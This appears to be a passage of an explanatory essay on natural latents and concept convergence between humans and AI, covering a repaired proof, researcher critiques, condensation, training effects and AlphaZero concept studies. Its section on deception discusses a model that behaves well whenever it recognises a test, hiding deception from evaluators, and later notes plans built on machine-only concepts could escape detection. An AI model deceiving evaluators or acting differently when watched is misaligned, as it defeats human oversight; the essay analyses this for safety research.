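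In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most about nine times as large. One step replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random based on X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell believed that this resampling increased the errors by only a small multiple.

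In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood (2026) report finding a flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours in the hope of improving it. With David Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling could increase the error by an arbitrarily large factor.

At the end of October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the original proof. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can become arbitrarily large when one distribution gives a very low probability to something that another treats as likely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds one bit. By this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the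 original errors. Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure.

Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the original claim and failed, but their numerical searches suggested it was true. When every variable had two possible values, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, so a computer can check every step, and it uses the original measure of error. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon reduced this constant to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees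 only that some deterministic latent has an error below about 18 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for most concepts. A constant of 96 still allows an error of nearly one bit, enough to leave a yes-or-no question unanswered, while a constant of 2 would allow only 0.02 bits.

The mistake did not invalidate the theorems about translation, because they assume a deterministic latent and do not use resampling. The correction in the forum version of *Natural Latents* concerns an introductory remark that the paper could now use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality". The mistake therefore affected how widely the theorems apply, and the new proof partly restores that generality. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also proves the central theorem independently, in a few lines of information theory.

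### Criticism from other alignment researchers

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the most detailed critique of Wentworth's programme in March 2023. They objected that its main results held only for infinitely large systems and did not cover how minds represent abstractions. Wentworth agreed with both points. The 2025 theorems address the first, since they apply to just two observables and explicitly bound the error. *The Plan* still lists the second, the problem of representation, as unsolved.

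The three critics also argued that Wentworth's definitions depended on an arbitrary choice of variables. Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred choice because causes act locally, and it would make no sense to build one variable out of five distant patches of space. One critic was not convinced, because physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, and these variables combine distant things. *Natural Latents* does not resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some division into X₁ and X₂.

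Another complaint was the lack of major experiments, even though Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks. He also thought that whether an experiment measured the right thing would depend on details he had not yet worked out. Working out those details first is reasonable, but it leaves the hypothesis with little direct support. In *The Plan*, Wentworth still describes work on how trained networks represent the world as much less advanced than work on physical systems.

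Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, shared Wentworth's hope but was less confident in the mathematics. In his review, also from March 2023, he made the same complaint about infinite systems. He pointed out that a theorem about infinitely many variables doesn't clearly apply to windows, since the world contains only finitely many of them.

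Soares also thought that Wentworth was assuming what he needed to explain. One of Wentworth's theorems described what follows if a small summary captures everything that a large body of data reveals about some underlying quantity. Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist so often, and Wentworth agreed that the missing explanation was a big gap. The newer theory has a similar gap, since its theorems show what follows if a concept is a natural latent, but not that "window" or "tree" is one.

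Soares suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would include a huge number of other abstractions. A mind would then pay attention to some of them and not others, depending on its architecture, training and objectives. The translation theorem is compatible with this, because it applies only to an AI that models the relationship between the same two parts of the world. A commenter on *The Plan* raised a similar worry about human values, arguing that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for minds built like ours and less so for AIs. If so, the theory will work best for concepts like temperature and worst for many of the concepts that people most want an AI to share.

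### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also addresses when different minds will arrive at the same concepts, but it allows for many latents at once. Each latent contributes to a particular set of observations. A model's score on a group of observations is the total information in all the latents that contribute to any of them. This total can't be lower than the information in the observations themselves, and the closer it is to that minimum, the better. A good condensation comes close to the minimum for every group.

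*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on the first point alone but very badly on the last point alone, because that score also counts the information from the 35 earlier points. Another model generates all the points from a single long vector, and it scores well only on the full set. A model with separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the shape of the clusters scores much better on most sets of points. All three models could make the same predictions, so the score can be used to choose between theories that are equally good according to Quine's argument.

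If two models both have perfect scores, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the broader latents above it. If the scores are imperfect, some information may leak into neighbouring concepts, and this guarantee becomes weaker and more complicated.

One can turn a natural latent into a simple condensation with at most twice the error, and the theorem that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation is more realistic about concepts that have parts, or that apply to only some observations. But its main agreement result requires more of the AI, because it guarantees shared concepts only if both models organise their information efficiently. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem holds for any mediating latent Bob uses, even an inefficient one. Whether trained networks organise information efficiently enough for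 condensation is an empirical question.

### Is deception a natural latent?

The answer depends on which parts of the world one chooses as X₁ and X₂. Mediation is likely to fail for a yes-or-no concept such as "this model is deceiving its evaluators". Two transcripts from a deceptive model may also share a goal or a cover story, so knowing that the model is deceptive would not make them independent. Translation is still possible, because the central theorem requires only the AI's latent to mediate, while the human concept just has to be redundant, like Carol's median. The important question is whether one could detect the deception from either of two separate parts of the world alone.

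A single false answer would not be enough, because Smith and colleagues' definition requires a systematic attempt and one answer could just be a mistake. Larger samples might work better, as they did for the coin. If a model regularly makes false statements that all serve the same purpose, an evaluator might recognise this in either half of a thousand transcripts. But more text would not help in a case like the loan-summarising model, where a plan and a habit could look the same.

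The most worrying case is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Let X₁ be its behaviour in tests and X₂ its behaviour everywhere else. X₂ may reveal the deception, but X₁ looks just like the behaviour of an honest model, so the redundancy condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. This is a general difficulty with deception, because a successful deceiver keeps evidence out of the places where others will look, whereas nothing hides the temperature of a gas from a thermometer.

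One could instead choose the model's internal representations as X₁ and its behaviour outside tests as X₂. Redundancy would then require the representations to reveal the deception by themselves. The argument can't assume that they do, because that is what the evaluators wanted to find out.

The theory better supports a concept of deception that applies to lies people have already exposed. After a fraud, the emails, the bank records and a confession may each be enough to show that someone deceived the investors. An AI whose latents explained how these records fit together would have the information needed to infer the deception. This would not show that the AI uses the same concept when it misleads someone itself.

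When redundancy fails, the theorem no longer guarantees translation for every possible AI. A particular AI could still share the human concept of deception for another reason, such as having learned from a vast amount of human writing about lies.

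## The view that convergence depends on shared data and training

Some researchers think much of the convergence found so far depends on the data, designs and training methods that models share. For example, if a model has a concept of deception only because it learned from human writing about lies, a model trained on something else might not have it.

A post from May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, argues for this view with an analogy from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved very similar bodies from very different ancestors, which biologists call convergent evolution. All three needed to move fast through water without wasting energy, and few body shapes allow that. But the shark's shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks.

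According to the post, learning systems should arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. They all face pressure to describe data briefly, because computation uses energy. An exact description of an apple's atoms would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but treating the apple as one object reduces this to a handful, such as its position and momentum. On this view, the reduction is so large that human brains, animal brains and even video compression software should all make use of objects.

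Other influences are less universal. Learners may share only the laws of physics, or they may also share a scale (people think in terms of roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram), a set of sensors, or a supply of human text. In the post's thought experiment, aliens who land on Earth would know arithmetic and geometry, because those are useful under any physics like ours. If they were about our size and did similar things, they would probably also have concepts like containers, tools and agents. They would get concepts such as money, smiles and promises mainly from studying people. "Deceive" seems to fall between the last two groups, because any creature that competes with others could benefit from misleading them, but what counts as a lie depends partly on human conventions.

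The post mainly argues that agreement among similar learners doesn't show that the concept they agree on is a feature of the world. It accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, but says they don't determine which concepts a particular learner will use or how well those concepts will survive a change in training.

### Which conditions matter

An earlier post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that two systems need similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals to converge, and that requiring so many shared conditions leaves little of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

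It illustrates the last two with a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. An agent moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. Suppose the agent earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory could store separate instructions for each of the 36 pixels. An agent whose program has to be short would do better with one rule for each half, so it would find the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" useful. Now suppose another agent, also limited to a short program, earns points for a white border and a black centre. It would find "border" and "centre" useful instead, even though it sees the same grid.

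A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it concerns capable, general-purpose systems, and that narrower ones may use only some of the natural abstractions. On this view, differences in sensors should matter less as capabilities grow. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as science advanced. The defender added that the hypothesis would be weakened if capable, general-purpose systems shared an environment but used different abstractions because their goals or constraints differed. By that standard, the agents in the pixel game are far too narrow to be evidence against it.

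Another commenter put both agents on the same board. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so the first agent also needs the concepts "border" and "centre". By the same reasoning, an AI that works among people has a reason to learn human concepts whatever its own goals are, though it might use them only to predict people.

The meaning of "similar" is also disputed. If a concept is a cluster of similar things, it depends on how one measures similarity. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be spread out when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Two systems might therefore share concepts only because they happen to measure similarity in the same way.

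Defenders reply that the theory of natural latents doesn't use distances. Its conditions concern information, which stays the same under any reversible relabelling:

I(f(X); g(Y)) = I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the information that X and Y share, and f and g are any reversible functions. One commenter gave the example of dots drawn from two sources and then warped until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still refers to two sources, and one can still guess fairly well which source each dot came from. This answers the objection about similarity, but only for reversible changes. A black-and-white camera, for example, discards colour that cannot be recovered. Researchers also still have to choose which parts of the world a latent is meant to connect.

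The two views may also differ less than they seem to. The wings of birds and bats evolved separately, and the physics of flight explains why both work. Such convergence is evidence of real structure in the world, and perhaps this is all that "natural" needs to mean. A commenter on the May 2026 post argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. If those pressures are enough to produce a concept, calling it convergent is little different from calling it natural. The difference matters for concepts that also require human senses, interaction with people or human text. The same commenter guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction.

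### Data that people measured and selected

Even a system trained only to predict efficiently needs data, and so far people have supplied it. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, and microphones record the range that human ears can hear. People also decide what to photograph, write down and keep. A vision model trained on photographs of cars and a language model trained on text about cars may become similar partly because people took the photographs and wrote the text with the same interests in mind. This weakens one of Huh and colleagues' best arguments, that a language model can't learn the quirks of a photograph collection, because the model can still learn the human interests that shaped the collection.

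Adding more kinds of data would not remove this influence, because satellite images, medical scans and protein structures also come from instruments people designed to study things they cared about. Critics suggest that a model trained only on simulations of quantum particles, or on the large-scale structure of the universe, might develop concepts with no everyday counterpart.

The argument is stronger for what the data cover than for the patterns in them. For example, people design thermometers but don't decide what temperatures they record. Edamadaka and colleagues also found convergence in molecular models, so it is not limited to things people can see, although scientists produced and selected the data those models learned from.

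Developers also reuse the same datasets. GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. To test the effect of such overlap, they trained pairs of small models with the same design and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common from none to all. In nearly every setup, more overlap produced more similar representations, even on test data unlike the training data.

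They then kept the images identical and varied the task. Each image contained a shape and a digit, in some colour. When one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit, their representations were less similar than when both learned to name everything. Changing both the data and the task had the strongest effect, although the experiments are hard to compare exactly because they used different datasets.

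The experiments give some support to both Huh and colleagues, who predicted the effect of shared tasks, and their critics, who predicted the effect of shared data. But the experiments do not show how much of the similarity between large models comes from either. Even the pairs with no training examples in common learned from different parts of the same collection.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that language models use for the numbers 0 to 999. In every model tested, the vectors contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, even though the models had very different designs. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so the similarity between models may come from the data rather than from a shared concept of number.

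Fu and colleagues therefore used a harder test. They checked whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It did no better than guessing for an LSTM, an older design trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's repeating patterns were more prominent. When the researchers moved the numbers into unrelated passages, the transformer's score fell to 29. The data alone was enough to produce the repeating patterns, but the more useful similarity, a readable last digit, also required the right design.

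The same researchers also trained models only on addition, with no human text. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models processed them in blocks of three digits, and two different training algorithms led to the same structure. When each number fitted into a single block, the structure varied with the algorithm and even with the random starting point. The results differ because adding long numbers block by block requires a model to work out remainders after division by 1,000 (for example, 700 + 600 leaves 300 in the block and carries 1), while adding short numbers does not.

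When models added in base 15 instead of base 10, the probes could now read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The models had converged without human text, but arithmetic works equally well in any base, and the structure they converged on depends on which base people chose for writing the numbers.

### Theories that do not join smoothly

The idea that models are converging on reality resembles convergent realism, an older view that successful scientific theories come ever closer to a true description of a world that exists independently of us. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis to it.

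In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan objected to convergent realism by pointing out that some very successful theories relied on things that do not exist, such as the ether that physicists once thought carried light. A model could similarly make good predictions using a latent variable that corresponds to nothing in the world.

Other objections concern how theories relate to each other. In 1961 Ernest Nagel described one theory as reducing to another if its laws follow from the other's laws, with the help of "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. Even textbook examples don't quite meet this definition. Galileo's law says that objects falling near the ground have a constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration is about 0.003% lower at a height of 100 metres, so it slightly contradicts Galileo's law, which follows from it only as an approximation. The meaning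 of "mass" changes more between theories. In Newton's theory, a system's mass is the sum of its parts' masses, but in Einstein's it generally isn't.

Some theories fit together even less smoothly. Ray optics treats light as travelling along lines, and it should follow from wave optics as the wavelength shrinks to zero. But where many rays come together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. Real light produces a pattern of fine fringes there, and the philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns takes ideas from both theories. If physics has many cases like this, a system that learned from data at every scale might end up with a patchwork of models instead of a single model of reality.

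These objections count against a single, final set of concepts, but less against translating any one concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for approximation, and Newton's concept of mass is still accurate enough for building bridges. Deception happens at the scale of everyday life, so the differences between physical theories have little bearing on it. Laudan's objection is more relevant, because evaluators could easily assume that a latent corresponds to the human concept it resembles just because it predicts well.

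### What the Platonic hypothesis adds to its mathematics

Two papers presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 make a narrower objection to Huh and colleagues. *Reality and Practice* accepts their evidence of convergence and the way they measured it, but argues that neither the measurements nor the proof requires anything like Plato's ideal objects. The measurements concern only how a model's representations relate to one another, and the endpoint of the proof is a statistic about which observations occur together.

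The paper offers an alternative based on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that the things we call by one name, such as games, may have no single feature in common, only a family resemblance. On this reading, images and words are connected because people use words while dealing with the things they see, and models are converging on that human practice. Physical facts constrain the practice but do not fully determine it. Because practices change, a model trained on the writing of another century might converge on somewhat different concepts even if the world had stayed the same.

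*The Concept of Representation in ML* uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to ask what makes a representation about one thing and not another. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dogs, or horses in poor light" and always be right. Correlations cannot settle which of these it represents. Similarity between models can't either, because two models that both confused horses with dogs would have very similar representations.

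The paper recommends studying how the rest of the system uses the state, and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task. A safety researcher who found the same "deception" direction in ten models would still have to study this in at least one of them.

### Concepts inherited from language

Text differs from other data because it contains human concepts as well as information about the world. When someone writes that a person lied, they have judged that the concept of lying applies. A model that learns to predict such sentences has to learn something about how people make that judgement, whether or not "lie" is a natural abstraction.

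*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* partly accepts a strong version of this idea, in which any system that learns a human language also learns the ontology that comes with it. It also points out that many concepts exist only because of some human purpose. Nobody would have a reason to invent the concept of a pawn without the game of chess. A system that knew only the physical world would see a pawn as a small piece of wood, while one that learned from chess books would acquire the concept along with the game.

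The concepts that models inherit from human language might be enough to support a safety claim about today's models. But this inheritance depends on how developers train the models, and they can change their methods. Anyone who relied on it in a safety case would need to describe the training data and check the claim again after any large change in training.

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) tested whether similar structure can appear without training on text prediction. It compared language and vision-language models with a model that learned to carry out commands by imitating examples. The action model's representations of the commands matched those of the other models with scores of 0.49 to 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that learning to act can produce some of the same structure as learning to predict text. However, the commands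 were in human language, so the action model still received human categories through its training.

### What should happen under reinforcement learning

If human text accounts for much of the similarity, models should become less similar as they learn more from reinforcement learning and from self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself. A reward for a correct answer doesn't favour human concepts over any others that work. Models also learn from their own attempts, so a small early difference between two models can affect everything they learn later. This already matters in practice, since xAI said when it presented Grok 4 in 2025 that it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the initial training on text.

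*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this concern about Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, which some people believe acquired a general concept of good. If that concept is natural, it should be fairly stable. If it depends on particular training conditions, it could match the human concept in familiar cases but diverge from it under strong optimisation, much as image classifiers that usually agree with people can fail on slightly altered pictures. The post does not settle which is true.

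Apart from AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely from self-play, the evidence for the prediction comes mostly from small vision networks. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (2021) compared eight networks with the same design, trained on the same family of images but with different objectives. The one trained with reinforcement learning differed most from the others. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to find food and survive in a simulated three-dimensional world. Agents with different network designs developed different representations of that world and behaved differently in it.

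The difference may be greater for more abstract features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain* (Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that had learned to play a 3D computer game with a network trained by supervised learning. Both kinds predicted activity in the brain's early visual areas about equally well, but the supervised network predicted activity in the higher areas better. But all these systems were narrow, so a defender of natural abstractions could argue that their tasks never required the full set of concepts.

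The evidence from language models points the other way so far. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of two pretrained Qwen models. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions to the same problems. They compared the copies with the originals using a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the representations of several models with one shared dictionary of features.

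Most features were common to the original and the trained copies. Supervised fine-tuning added many new features and removed some old ones, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. The researchers found the same pattern in a Llama model. They also looked at questions that only the copy trained with reinforcement learning had answered correctly, and identified a small set of features that were more active in that copy than in the original. When they amplified these features in one of the original models, it correctly answered 56% of such questions on a science test. Reinforcement learning had apparently improved the model's use of features it already had.

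*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning expands a model's representations, while reinforcement learning compresses them towards directions that help earn the reward. This compression could preserve human concepts or discard human distinctions that don't affect the reward.

These findings are a poor guide to the effects of much heavier reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues studied models that had first learned from human text, and the extra training seems to have been a single pass through a set of mathematics problems. They also compared each trained model with its own starting point. A direct test would put several different models through long reinforcement learning and measure whether they became less similar to one another and to people. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement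 learning gives language models new abilities or only sharpens existing ones, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) notes that almost all the work on this question has measured changes in the models' outputs, not in their representations.

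## The view that capable systems form concepts humans lack

Some researchers accept that machines and people share many concepts but expect capable machines to have others that people lack. Been Kim, who studies how to interpret AI systems at Google DeepMind, pictures this as two partly overlapping sets, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. The human-only part is H − M, and the machine-only part is M − H. She also used this image in her later work with Hewitt and Geirhos.

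In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues argue that machines do have concepts humans lack and that people can learn from them. They point out that most research on interpreting AI looks only at shared concepts, because researchers usually start with a human concept and search for it in the model. Machine-only concepts matter for safety claims because evaluators can test only for plans they would recognise. If a plan depended on a concept that people lack, evaluators might find no sign of deception or intended harm and still miss the danger.

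Schut and colleagues consider three reasons why a machine might outperform people. It may have more computing power, it may reason in new ways with knowledge people already have, or it may have knowledge that people lack. They call both new reasoning and new knowledge "super-human knowledge", so their evidence for M − H could come from either.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good place to look for concepts humans lack because it became stronger at chess than any human player without seeing a human game. It began as a random network and learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

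Yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an early study of AlphaZero's representations, found many familiar concepts. It treats a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers wrote separate formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, covering features such as pins, forks and pawn structure.

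The researchers fed AlphaZero positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that the network computed at each of its 20 main layers. They then trained a separate linear probe for each concept, layer and stage of AlphaZero's training to predict the concept from these numbers. A probe's prediction is w · z + b, where z is the network's vector for the position, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted each probe by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushed most of the weights to zero. Comparing the probes showed at which layers and stages of training each concept could be predicted from the network's numbers.

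They scored the probes on new positions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average or, for yes-or-no concepts, guessing at random. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board, to check whether the network had made a concept easier to read, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept, to check whether a probe could fit anything.

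Probes could easily detect many concepts in AlphaZero's network. After 64,000 of its million training steps, probes at layer 10 predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with a score above 0.75. They also predicted well whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Accuracy on the checkmate threat rose through the layers, which suggests that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, without relying entirely on the search to do so. A second training run gave very similar results.

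The probes did worse on Stockfish's general measure of threats. The material difference between the two sides was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder later, perhaps because the network no longer needed it after using it in a calculation. A few concepts scored near zero throughout. Many of the failures were concepts about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty on weights may partly explain this. A board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn concept may need more of the network's activations than the penalty allows.

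McGrath and colleagues found an explanation for some of the largest errors. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where a probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's evaluation did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because another part of the program plays out exchanges before applying it, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. Both programs have something like the concept of who is winning, but its content differs because they use it differently.

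These results are some evidence against the idea that models share human concepts only because they learn from human data. But people and AlphaZero share the rules of chess, and a concept like "can capture the queen" follows almost directly from those rules. The probes also show only that the network's activations correlate with a concept, so AlphaZero might instead use something that usually accompanies it. Because the probes tested only for human concepts, they could not have found a concept that people lack.

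### Searching for concepts without human labels

Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's choices between plans. During its search, AlphaZero compares many lines, or sequences of moves, and picks one. The researchers assumed that it often picks a line because some concept is more present there than in the lines it rejects. They represented the concept as a vector v, measured its strength in a position by v · z, and found v by solving this problem:

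minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's vector for the position at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding vector for a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful answer also requires some minimum difference between the two sides. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than similar ones.

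Suppose the network computed only two numbers for each position. On the chosen line they are (2, 5) and then (3, 4), and on the rejected line they are (1, 6) and then (2, 2). The first number is higher by 1 on the chosen line at both steps, while the second is lower at the first step and higher at the next. If the difference has to be at least 1, the solution is v = (1, 0), so the concept depends only on the first number.

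Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with many rejected lines that branched off at different points, so fewer vectors fit by coincidence. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They first tested the general approach on concepts people had already labelled. In a late layer, the vectors satisfied the condition on unseen positions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. As few as ten examples were often enough to find a vector for a piece. The researchers also found that shifting the network's numbers in the direction of a strategic theme's vector could improve AlphaZero's results on puzzles about that theme. This is evidence, which the earlier probes could not provide, that AlphaZero uses at least some of these concepts.

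To find more advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which by the standard formula means scoring about 61% against the other.

They then checked whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

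### What the novelty test compares

A teachable concept may still be one that people already have. To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They passed both sets through AlphaZero's network and put the resulting vectors into two tables, one for each set. They used each table's rank, the number of independent directions in which its rows vary, as a rough measure of the number of concepts.

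The positions themselves had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones. In the last layer of the network's main body, the ranks were 8,269 and 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The difference was about 3% in a layer that helps choose moves, and there was little or no difference in two layers that help estimate who is winning.

The researchers used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of variation in the human games and in AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from a limited number of the human directions, and again from the same number of AlphaZero's directions. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter.

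The test compares AlphaZero's representations of its own games with its representations of human games, not with human representations. A concept that grandmasters understand but rarely use, because their opponents avoid the positions where it matters, could therefore pass as new. The test could also reject a concept that no human has, if AlphaZero's network detected it in human games. The test is better evidence that AlphaZero reaches unusual positions than that people could not understand them.

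### How four grandmasters scored

The human part of the study tested understanding more directly, with four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues did not reveal which result belonged to which player.

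| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

Schut and colleagues give percentages, which can be converted to counts using the number of puzzles in each test. The players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. All four improved, but a gain of one or two puzzles could easily be luck.

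The study by Schut and colleagues had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions or simply took a second test. The final puzzles also differed from the first ones, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. A player might have improved just by learning that AlphaZero's answers tend to be moves a human would dismiss. Kramnik also started with an advantage, because he had co-written the earlier study with McGrath and colleagues.

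However, the scores may understate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

### Qc1 instead of Rxh5

In one puzzle, White's pieces look active on the kingside, the right half of the board from White's point of view. Most players would continue there by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). The grandmaster who received this puzzle chose that move and thought it was White's only way to reach an equal position.

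AlphaZero, playing White, moved its queen back to its own first row with Qc1. White cannot break through on the kingside, so the plan is to bring the queen to c4 and regroup the other pieces on the queenside, the left half of the board. In AlphaZero's main line, Black moves the king to g7. White then puts its rooks on e1 and c2, moves the bishop to a4, advances a pawn to e5 and captures on c6 with the bishop. AlphaZero evaluates the resulting position as better for White. If Black instead moves the queen to e5, White's queen goes to c4 at once and captures on c6 two moves later. According to Schut and colleagues, Qc1 is the only way to keep an advantage.

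A chess player can follow every part of this plan. Switching to the other side of the board when an attack stalls is an old idea. It is hard to see that the idea applies here, where the pieces already seem to be in the right places. Schut and colleagues suspect that people are primed to continue what they have started, while AlphaZero changes plans more readily.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones

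Much of the study supports the view that AlphaZero mostly applies known concepts in unfamiliar places. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn advance to h6 before retreating it to e3, where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, which makes it viable in one line for White to give up the queen for less valuable pieces. Human players also use bishop moves to provoke weaknesses, but Schut and colleagues think the planned queen sacrifice is potentially new.

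They also measured how the discovered concepts related to human-labelled ones. One was strongly connected to space and to recapturing pieces. Another was connected to rook activity and, negatively, to king safety. Their explanation is that AlphaZero never learned human rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, so it weighs familiar considerations differently.

The grandmasters' reactions give some support to the stronger view, that the concepts themselves are new. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", and they missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first test. Studying examples did not always help. In one set of puzzles, about playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the examples but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards.

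A new concept and a new combination of old concepts differ less than they seem to. A fork in chess is just one piece attacking two others at once, but players treat it as a concept because it comes up often and is worth recognising quickly. People could name other useful new combinations for the same reasons.

The method also favours concepts close to human ones. It looks for sparse, linear vectors, discards any that a student network can't learn from examples, and presents the rest as chess puzzles. A concept that people could never grasp would have been unlikely to appear in the results. The study therefore supports the claim that AlphaZero has some concepts that grandmasters can learn, but it can't show how much of M − H they could learn.

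Unfamiliar uses of known concepts are a milder problem for safety vocabulary than concepts humans lack, because human words still describe each part of a system's plan. Evaluators could still miss the plan as a whole, just as the grandmasters overlooked Qc1 even though they knew all the relevant words.

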